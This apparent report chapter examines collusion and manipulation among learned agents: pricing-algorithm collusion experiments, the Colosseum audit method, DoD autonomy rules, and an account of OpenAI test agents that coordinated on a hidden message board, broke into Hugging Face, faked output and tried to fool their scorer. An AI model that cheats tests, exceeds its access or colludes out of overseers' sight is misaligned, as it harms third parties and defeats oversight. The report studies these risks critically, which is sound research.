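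Wan and colleagues' design keeps five robots and three AI agents in reserve, as well as alternate analysts, and each recovery takes a member out of action for a while. They therefore score the system on mission success minus weighted costs. In their worked example, AI analysis succeeds in 67% of missions and scores 0.38, while human review succeeds every time but scores −0.2 because it costs ten times as much. Whether a careful check is worthwhile depends on the weights, and a commander worried about friendly fire would choose different ones. The benefit is also uncertain, because the paper reports mission success under heavy attack as about 80% in its abstract but 60% in its introduction.

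Li and colleagues raised robustness by about 35% on average just by changing training settings. They found that having all agents share one neural network, a common practice, could reduce robustness. The study used about 230,000 hours of GPU time, but other developers can start from its findings. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) describes a method in which agents check the information they receive using messages relayed from two steps away in the communication network. This guarantees that they eventually learn the right values, but only against a restricted kind of attack.

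In *Are You Sure?*, an experiment with 303 participants, only 8.6% noticed that an AI agent was deceiving them, and experts did worse in some scenarios. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to verify, which would be hard to arrange in a firefight. More encouragingly, Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that training made cadets more appropriately sceptical of AI output without making them pessimistic about it.

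A patient attacker can defeat many of these checks by behaving well while they last. The trivia assistant would have seemed honest and useful in a test that ended after round ten. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) proves more generally that when compromised members appear to work normally and their attacks are unrestricted, no algorithm can use publicly visible feedback alone to certify that a team is secure. Armed forces are still developing ways to look for such weaknesses. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that DARPA is paying BAE Systems $3.9 million to work on methods for deployed systems, which currently lack effective ones.

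### Enemy manipulation is not collusion

In the trivia and StarCraft experiments, the hostile aim came from outside the team. The researchers rewarded the trivia assistant for harming its teammates and chose the StarCraft Stalker's false observations. The other members kept working for the team. Experiments with pricing algorithms show that collusion can emerge without an adversary.

A compromised member and collusion between members need different defences. Cross-checking can expose a single compromised member because the others gain nothing from its false reports. It would fail with two patrol robots that had learned to confirm each other's false reports, since both earn reward by doing so. Reinstalling clean software may fix a robot that an enemy has taken over, but not a colluding robot, because the collusion comes from its original software.

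An enemy could also tamper with training so that several agents learn to work together against their commander. Their behaviour might be identical to collusion that arose by itself, so investigators would need the training records to tell whether the cause was tampering or a badly chosen reward.

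## Learning agents that collude: pricing experiments and an audit method

The best-known evidence that agents can learn to collude without an enemy's help comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learned agents set prices in a simulated market. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they couldn't send each other messages, but they learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. Colosseum is a more recent project that tests for collusion in teams of language-model agents doing simulated office and hospital work. None of these experiments simulates a military team, so any conclusion about one is an inference.

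### Two sellers in a simulated market

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period both firms set a price at the same moment, and customers buy one product, the other, or neither. Firm i's share of customers follows a standard formula:

qᵢ = e^((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [ e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here pᵢ is the firm's price, aᵢ is the quality of its product, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ is larger when customers see the products as more different. The firm's profit is its margin times its share, (pᵢ − cᵢ)qᵢ, where cᵢ is the cost per unit. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, both charge about 1.47. If they set prices to maximise their combined profit, as a monopolist would, they charge about 1.9. The agents choose from 15 prices that cover slightly more than this range.

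Each agent learns by Q-learning, with a table in place of a neural network. The table has a row for every pair of prices the firms could have charged in the last period (225 of them) and a column for each price the agent could charge now. After each period the agent updates one of its 3,375 cells, using the rule that Calvano and colleagues give as

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ π + δ max Q(s′, a′) ]

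where s is the pair of prices from the last period, a is the price the agent chose, π is the profit it earned, and s′ is the new pair of prices. The maximum is over the prices a′ it could charge next. The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets. δ is the discount factor, written γ in the description of Dec-POMDPs.

To explore, the agent picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest value in its table. In the main experiment β was 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the agents chose at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million.

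To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues let the agents play until their strategies stopped changing and then computed the profit gain:

Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

The average profit gain compares the average profit π̄ with the competitive profit π_N and the monopoly profit π_M. It is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 runs of each, the average gain was between 70% and 90%, and in the main experiment it was 85%. In about half of the main experiment's runs, each agent's strategy was the best reply to the other's, and on average the agents earned only 0.2% less profit than they could have.

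The researchers also tested conditions in which collusion can't work. An agent that remembers no past prices can't punish a rival for undercutting it, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter an agent that gives little weight to future profits. Without memory, the profit gain was small. With δ at 0.35, the gain was 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points.

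### Forcing one agent to undercut

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the agents might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing one trained agent to cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Both agents then followed their learned strategies.

The other agent responded by cutting its own price, for example to about 1.54 when both had been charging 1.78. A short price war followed, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. Keeping the price high was usually more profitable than undercutting, since the forced cut left the undercutting agent worse off more than 95% of the time, with an average loss of 3–4% of its discounted profits.

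When the forced price cut was small, both agents then priced below it before climbing back, which fits punishment better than a simple drift back to a resting point. But Epivent and Lambin found that the same kind of agent also "punishes" a rival for raising its price, which is harder to explain as punishment because a rival's higher price is good for business. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this puzzling but say it doesn't make the collusion less genuine. The finding does suggest that the agents learned to react to any departure from the usual prices, and that "punishment" describes the effect of this habit better than its origin.

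### Slow learning and poor exploration

At middling values of α and β, the agents took 850,000 periods on average to settle down, which is about eight years if a firm changes its prices every five minutes. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue from a close study of the algorithm that there is no immediate reason for alarm. In the journal version, they add that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that don't matter to the firm, and that the experiments commit the competitors to using the same algorithm.

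Calvano and colleagues acknowledged from the start that it was an open question how quickly agents would learn to collude. They noted that profits begin to rise long before the agents settle, and that firms could train agents in a simulator first. In 2023 they also cited work by Frick, whose agents learned to collude much faster with an actor-critic method, the family that includes MADDPG.

The objection about speed is weak for military agents, because they would do most of their learning in a simulator. The pursuers in the Army's 2018 chase trained for 2.5 million steps, about three times as many as the pricing agents needed.

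The other main objection is that the agents only look collusive because they explored badly. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices even among agents with no memory, and among agents that cared only about today's profit. Neither kind has any reason not to undercut its rivals, so their high prices were a mistake. Calvano and colleagues call this spurious collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin also attribute such outcomes to imperfect exploration rather than clever algorithms. Its own analysis shows how prices can get stuck at a high level once experimentation ends.

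In their reply, Calvano and colleagues traced the spurious cases to how the agents explored. Asker and colleagues had started their agents with estimates that were far too high of what each price would earn. An agent tries a price, earns less than it estimated, lowers that one estimate and moves on to another price. This can go wrong if the agent tries undercutting at a bad moment, such as when its rival is charging very little, and then doesn't try it again.

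Calvano and colleagues tested both exploration methods in the same market, where a unit cost 1 and customers would pay up to 2. Agents without memory that explored at random ended up charging about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Those that instead started with inflated estimates charged much more. When the random explorers had a memory and gave enough weight to future profits, they earned over 80% of monopoly profits, and the undercutting test showed that they punished price cuts.

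This is a good answer for the original experiment, but it doesn't show how often real pricing software would collude. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms use Q-learning much, and cites a study in which Q-learning agents with enough random exploration did not collude. Random price cuts that never stopped might keep breaking up an agreement, but in Calvano and colleagues' experiments the cuts died out.

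Prices can also rise without collusion in the economists' sense. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, then set the price that looks best. If the firms start by trying prices in a similar range, they can all end up charging more than the competitive price without communicating or punishing each other. Software that ignores competitors can underestimate how readily customers switch, so a high price looks safer than it is.

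### A hypothetical: two opponents that learn to leave each other alone

The pricing agents made more money for the firms that owned them, and only the customers lost. But the same behaviour could work against the people who train the agents. In the following invented example, a military developer owns both sides.

Two learned agents fly on opposing sides in a simulator, and the developer wants each to give the other practice at fighting. They meet again and again, and both start every encounter undamaged. Each agent's reward depends on its own survival. It does best if it attacks a passive opponent, because that removes the only threat. Its points per encounter are:

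| | Opponent avoids | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent avoids** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent attacks** | 5 | 1 |

In a single encounter, attacking is better whatever the opponent does. Repeated encounters change this if the agents can remember what happened. Suppose each agent avoids the other until one of them attacks, after which both attack in every later encounter. If neither ever attacks, each collects

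3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

An agent that attacks gets 5 once and then 1 for ever:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Avoiding earns at least as many points as attacking when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. With δ = 0.9, avoiding is worth 30 points and attacking 14. With δ = 0.3, avoiding is worth about 4.3 and attacking 5.4. The threat is also believable because an agent under attack earns 1 point by fighting and 0 by staying passive.

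Permanent retaliation is fragile during training, since a single random attack would end the truce for good. Calvano and colleagues never saw their agents learn it, although it could have sustained monopoly prices in their market at any δ above about 0.4. Their agents learned to punish temporarily and then cooperate again. In the invented game, one round of retaliation is never enough, because the attacker gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next encounter, which counts for less. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ is at least about 0.62.

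Under these conditions a truce can hold, but two agents won't necessarily find one. The conditions also apply only if the agents don't know which encounter is the last. If they did, each would attack in the last one, so neither would have anything to lose by attacking in the one before, and so on back to the first.

If the agents did find a truce, neither would practise attacking or defending itself against a competent attack, which is the training the simulator was built to provide. Both would score 3 points per encounter instead of 1, so training would appear to be going well if the developer judged it by survival scores. But either policy would be poorly prepared for a real enemy that had no part in the truce.

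Forcing one agent to attack, like forcing a price cut, would help the developer diagnose the problem. If the other agent retaliates and later goes back to avoidance, the threat of retaliation is sustaining the truce. If the attack earns more points and the other agent doesn't respond, the agents probably haven't explored enough, and more random exploration might fix that.

Changing the reward would be a more reliable fix. If each agent scored its own points minus its opponent's, mutual avoidance and mutual attack would both be worth 0, so the agents would gain nothing from a truce. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight reward had a similar safeguard, since two agents that flew in opposite directions would both have lost points.

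### Colosseum: comparing what agents write with what they do

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion inside teams that are supposed to cooperate. They gave language-model agents three simulated tasks: scheduling meetings, routing patients and supplies between hospitals, and dividing up software jobs. The agents discussed a plan over several rounds, and then each one acted.

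The researchers write each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP), ⟨A, X, D, F, α⟩. A is the set of agents, X the decisions to be made, D the options for each decision, and α (here not a learning rate) records which agent makes which decision. F is a set of scoring functions, each of which depends on some of the decisions. The team's objective is their sum:

F(**x**) = Σₖ fₖ(**x**)

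where **x** is the full list of choices. Unlike a Dec-POMDP, a DCOP has no sequence of steps. This makes it less realistic, but it lets an auditor change one agent's choice and recalculate the score at once, without running the whole mission again.

A coalition is a group of two or more agents within the team. It may care about some hidden objective F_c as well as the intended one, F_n. Nakamura and colleagues represent the mixture as

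(1 − λ) F_n(**x**) + λ F_c(**x**)

so that λ = 0 is a loyal agent and λ = 1 is one that ignores its assigned task. The coalition is collusive to degree Δ if its choices pull the intended score at least Δ below what the team achieves in normal operation. This shortfall is called regret. It can't prove collusion alone, since two agents that chose badly by accident would produce it too.

They therefore also measure who bears the loss. An agent's regret is how many more points it could have earned by changing its choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members.

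Suppose robots A, B, C and D each pick a street to search. A and B falsely report that two good streets are blocked. C settles for a street worth 4 points when it could have had 7, and D takes 5 when it could have had 6. A and B could not have done better. The outsiders' average regret is 2 and the coalition's is 0, so its advantage is 2, and the team as a whole has lost 4 points. (The measure has a blind spot. If A and B simply claim the best streets first and there is a penalty for doubling up, C and D have no better option left, so their regret is zero.)

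For the messages, a separate language model, GPT-5.4, reads the agents' conversations and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. Nakamura and colleagues checked it against three people who rated 36 transcripts. It agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual person did, though agreement was only moderate on the questions about manipulating others. An auditor who has both measures can separate four cases:

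| | Coalition gains from its actions | No gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages look collusive** | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" |
| **Messages look innocent** | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

In the main experiment, they tested 19 models under three conditions. In the control condition, all agents used one public channel. In the second, two agents chosen at random also got a private channel, with no change to their instructions. In the third, the two agents with the private channel were told to maximise their own combined reward. Compared with the control:

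| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The abstract concludes that most models tend to collude when they get a secret channel. The results for the private channel alone only weakly support this. If the channel had no effect, 11 or more of the 19 models would still show a positive result by chance about a third of the time. The appendix to *COLOSSEUM* contains a better test. With the private channel, the average message rating rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), so the channel reliably changed how the agents talked. Their advantage rose by 0.31, but this increase was not significant (interval −0.52 to 1.19).

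Even the change in how the agents talk may be fairly innocent. In one example, an agent with a private channel tells another which job it wants and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. The rating scale gives 2 points for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

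GPT-4.1-mini may have gone further than the other models. When the researchers ran it with 50 random starting points instead of ten, its pairs gained a statistically significant advantage from the private channel (p = 0.02). But they chose this model for the larger run because its result already looked large, and they describe the finding as exploratory.

Telling agents to collude had a much clearer effect on their messages, but didn't always make them good at colluding. Pairs of Kimi-K2-Instruct agents planned to collude and then often passed up better options, even when they chose first. With this model, a simple instruction to maximise the pair's reward also gave the pair a bigger advantage than instructions that encouraged deception.

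A coalition's power also depended on who was in it. In the hospital task, one agent controls the shared supplies. Coalitions that included it and set out to do damage raised the team's regret (where 0 is the best possible result) from 0.04–0.09 to 0.16–0.3. Coalitions of ordinary departments did less harm because they had fewer options. In a military team, the obvious agent to watch would be one that allocates ammunition or drones.

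### Auditing agents that have no words

The half of this method that relies on a judge reading the agents' plans would carry over badly to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Colosseum's judge can read the plans because the agents write in English. Two robots that signal with a quarter-turn leave only a record of movements, and the pricing agents didn't signal at all.

The half of the audit that measures actions carries over better, provided the auditor knows what the commander wanted. The patrol robots that confirm each other's false reports earn the highest available reward, so their regret measured against that reward is zero. The auditor can detect the loss only by scoring them on something else, such as whether anyone visited the street. The same is true of the two agents with a truce, whose survival scores are excellent. Colosseum avoids this problem because the researchers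 wrote the intended objective themselves and know every agent's contribution to it.

Real missions also unfold over time, so to find out what would have happened if one robot had turned left, an auditor would have to simulate the rest of the mission, probably many times. Nakamura and colleagues leave this to future work, along with teams that mix different models. They also assume that the auditor already knows which agents are in the coalition. A team of forty has 780 possible pairs, before counting larger groups. Nakamura and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the subject of the next section, as a case of agents using message boards to pursue their own aim.

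### Can designers prevent collusion?

One hopeful view is that collusion is delicate, so agents with different designs, incentives or partners will struggle to keep it up. Calvano and colleagues' further experiments give this some support:

| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two equal firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's costs a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| A firm that enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
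| Trained agents just after a change of partner | About 20% |

All these changes reduced collusion, but none eliminated it. Unequal costs, which gave the firms different incentives, reduced it surprisingly little. With three firms, the gain rose again to about 75% when the agents had more time to explore. Changing partners had the largest effect because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating, but the new pairs were colluding again in less than a tenth of the original training time. The agents recovered because they kept learning, so policies that developers freeze after training could not recover this way.

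We know less about mixing different kinds of algorithm. Calvano and colleagues suspected that collusion is easier among programs of the same class and called for more work on mixed groups. Den Boer and colleagues also see this as a weak point in the evidence. The number of prices agents can choose from can matter too. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), where two sellers take turns to set prices, agents with a short list of prices learned to collude, while those with a longer list increasingly fell into price cycles that still kept prices above the competitive level.

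In Colosseum, when a monitor read the private channel and posted any suspicious exchange where the whole team could see it, the advantage of pairs told to collude fell from 3.80 to 0.42. In a separate test, giving every agent a trustworthy record of a colleague's availability cut acceptance of a false rumour about that colleague from 8 cases in 40 to none. But the monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who does which job, even a harmless one. In a military team, that rule would also flag two drones that had sensibly divided a search area.

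*Institutional AI* claims that safety training can't rule out collusion. This is hard to refute because the claim leaves open how common the conditions for collusion are. The experiments here support the more modest conclusion that designers can make collusion pointless if they control the rewards, as with the two opponents in the simulator, or impossible if they remove the memory it depends on. If they can do neither, they can probably make it rarer and weaker.

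Most of these measures would also damage coordination that the commander wants. Teammates need memory to respond to each other, and changing partners disrupts useful conventions as readily as harmful ones, as it did in Hanabi. A team of agents with deliberately different designs might collude less, but it could also fail to coordinate when a soldier's life depends on it.

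## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, language-model agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, and nobody had told them to work together or to attack anyone.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, gives the fullest account of how the agents worked together. It was written by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Both reports draw heavily on the agents' chains of thought, the text the agents wrote while working out what to do. METR bases its statements about what an agent believed or wanted on that text.

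### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a particular vulnerability. The agent has to use it to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their capabilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

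Some of the tasks were impossible because the vulnerability couldn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30–40%, according to METR, while OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. OpenAI's count may leave out some impossible tasks, since some recorded solutions may have come from cheating. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join the board.

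| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes on an internal service that supplies software |
| 27 June | Responders find agents using the service as a message board during an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run can continue |
| 4–7 July | Agent traffic crashes the service; OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of it, adds restrictions and restarts its tests |
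| 8 July | Agents set up a new board and reach the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posts them on the board |
| 11–13 July | Agents run their own commands on 41 Hugging Face production workers and copy four private code repositories, until Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion; OpenAI contacts it the next day as a worried customer |
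| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to credentials that match those stolen from Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, the day after it made the connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the missed warnings. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or understand its significance in early July, although responders had come across it in June.

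### How information and tasks spread

The main board began on 8 July, when an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 left a message asking other agents for help. It had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed traces of them on the shared service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In METR's rough automatic sorting, about half of these offered information or ideas, a quarter asked for something, and 5% explicitly coordinated work, for example by claiming a job or telling others to wait.

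Agents often understood cryptic messages at once. METR suggests they shared so much context because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. Hanabi agents trained by self-play have a similar advantage with their own copies. But OpenAI's agents wrote in clipped English, so newcomers could learn the board's conventions by reading it. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea and told others to leave replies in its mailbox, and the practice caught on.

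The agents quickly took on different roles. On the morning of 9 July, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget found the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent became the main coordinator. It divided the work into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often split up and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

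Other agents "owned" a shared file or project and could tell the rest to leave it alone. Recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. When one recruit hesitated, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". The recruit's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

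The attack on Hugging Face spread in the same way. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent repeated the method and posted it, and a third set up a place on the board to organise the work. Within hours, hundreds of agents switched to the attack, and many specialised in one part of it. New coordinators took over, and the original coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5%.

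The coordination was uneven. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to gain access, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

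METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some experiments needed one agent to end its run so that others could learn from the result. But by 13 July the group had found no general way to fool the test, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the last of the 11 that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The attack then faded, but so many other agents had also stopped that we can't tell how much it depended on its coordinators.

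### The agents that stayed out

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack, and most of the other 500 probably never faced the choice. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly, so at most about 50 of the 500 non-participants came from this group. METR reported little about the others. Some had probably finished before the attack, and others may have found the board only as the attack was ending.

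Few agents are known to have refused on principle. One called the attack malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it.

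The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents in the test. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands, and most never used this board. The 90% figure therefore describes agents that had already joined a group devoted largely to cheating, and it would be wrong to expect the same rate from every agent that saw the chance.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by cheating. They therefore thought they needed a way to make cheating look legitimate. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed just by submitting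 the flags.

METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
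| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to give one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. METR did not check these labels in detail. The order of events is better evidence of the agents' motives, because they already had the flags and had spent most of the previous day and a half trying to fool the scorer. The main coordinator also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection between the company's systems and the test.

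According to OpenAI's report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had described the motive similarly in July. This could be true even of agents that already had the flag, since they might have looked for a genuine solution to make their records convincing.

### Does "emergent collusion" fit?

Emergent collusion is unprogrammed coordination among agents that serves an aim in conflict with that of the people responsible for them. The aims here clearly conflicted, because OpenAI wanted to measure whether its models could exploit a given vulnerability, while the agents worked on faking success. The agents also recognised the conflict. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the actions misaligned with the goals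 of the assigned tasks.

No one had programmed this coordination, but training had prepared the agents for it. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, which these agents weren't using. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes improvised other channels during training and that rewards had reinforced the habit. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

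Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments, and METR noticed none that took from the group while avoiding shared work. Both observations count against the view that the agents were only reward hacking in parallel, with each one using the board to look up ways of earning its own reward that the designers didn't intend. However, the volunteers often had little to lose, because many believed they had already spoiled their own chances. One agent that had invented a risky experiment cancelled its own attempt to protect its score.

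METR also raises the possibility that agents took assignments on the board as instructions. This may explain why some of them joined, but the work still served the wrong aim. Unlike the pricing agents, these agents didn't need a threat of punishment to keep cooperating, because most of them were pursuing the same goal. This is close to what Hammond and colleagues call joint misalignment.

There was some concealment, though collusion doesn't require it. At least 20% of the agents METR studied were clearly interested in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked output. All the fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents also often tried to avoid automated security checks. They seldom wrote about deceiving people, and the clearest examples were weak, such as a harmless-sounding description attached to a malicious code change. SC Media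 UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* is right to call this collusion, but most of it took place on a board that anyone with access could read, so a judge like Colosseum's would have had plenty to flag.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, locked away the research model and rebuilt the systems that the agents had compromised. It also plans to isolate research more strongly, monitor chains of thought more closely, change its training and set up a central incident-response process. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. That seems right, because better isolation would not change the agents' tendency to cheat together.

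OpenAI's ordinary product safeguards might have helped a great deal. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tried. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own safeguards against an attack it already knew about.

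### What the logs could and could not settle

METR and Redwood's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. An AI analyst traced 93 of 100 messages they picked at random to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. This is strong evidence that the transcripts covered most of the activity on the main board.

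OpenAI first gave them about 285 selected transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. They didn't discover the faked output until their last visit, when they had the larger set, so an audit that stopped after the first visit would have missed it.

The transcripts were too long for people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, did most of the analysis. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining. In one case it did not make clear that the disguised code change was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have detected a lie.

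The reports also appear to conflict on whether tampering affected the records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found faked output in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. These accounts can both be true only if those transcripts differ from the logs OpenAI describes.

The investigation focused on 7–13 July, so it didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators also couldn't rerun the research model, for example to see whether it would still cheat if every task were possible. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it mentioned every important removal, but admits that wanting to encourage companies to invite outside investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

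### How far the comparison reaches

No soldiers or weapons were involved, so the incident can't show whether agents would collude against a human teammate or whether the teammate would notice. The agents also had days to work, a shared place to write and many copies of themselves. A few robots searching a building would have none of these, but language-model agents helping a headquarters plan supplies would work in much more similar conditions.

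Impossible tasks could occur in either setting. A commander may order robots to search a building they can't enter, and a false report could then earn more reward than an honest one, as in the patrol example. Designers could reward agents for reporting that a task can't be done, and give them a person to report to. Neither report includes a test of whether these measures would have kept the ExploitGym agents from cheating.

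## Testing and approving learned teams for military use

In the United States, the main rules for deciding whether an armed learned team is safe enough to give to a unit are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The rules apply to a weapon based on what it can do, whether its behavior was learned or programmed by engineers.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The new edition was due in early September, but as of December 2026 it isn't clear whether the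 Pentagon has issued it. The requirements described here are from the 2023 edition, except where the text mentions the first edition.

### What the directive requires

The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 edition, told Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon but sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous ones.

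The directive requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee wants to write the same phrase into law. The phrase can't mean that a person must approve every shot, because the directive allows weapons that fire without further intervention. Officials have a lot of room to decide how much judgement is appropriate for a given weapon and mission.

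The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), who wrote to the defense secretary about the planned rewrite, says the procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a limited area, allow people to stop them, and resist enemy manipulation.

These rules are meant to prevent unintended engagements, such as an attack on friendly troops. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 edition's list of possible causes, which includes human error, failures in how people and machines interact, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. The quoted causes don't include miscoordination between machines, though the list was not meant to be complete.

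If the way a weapon operates changes, for instance through machine learning, it has to be tested again to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment, unless the weapons meet specific exemptions, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. The 2023 edition added a flowchart and a working group to help officials, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon.

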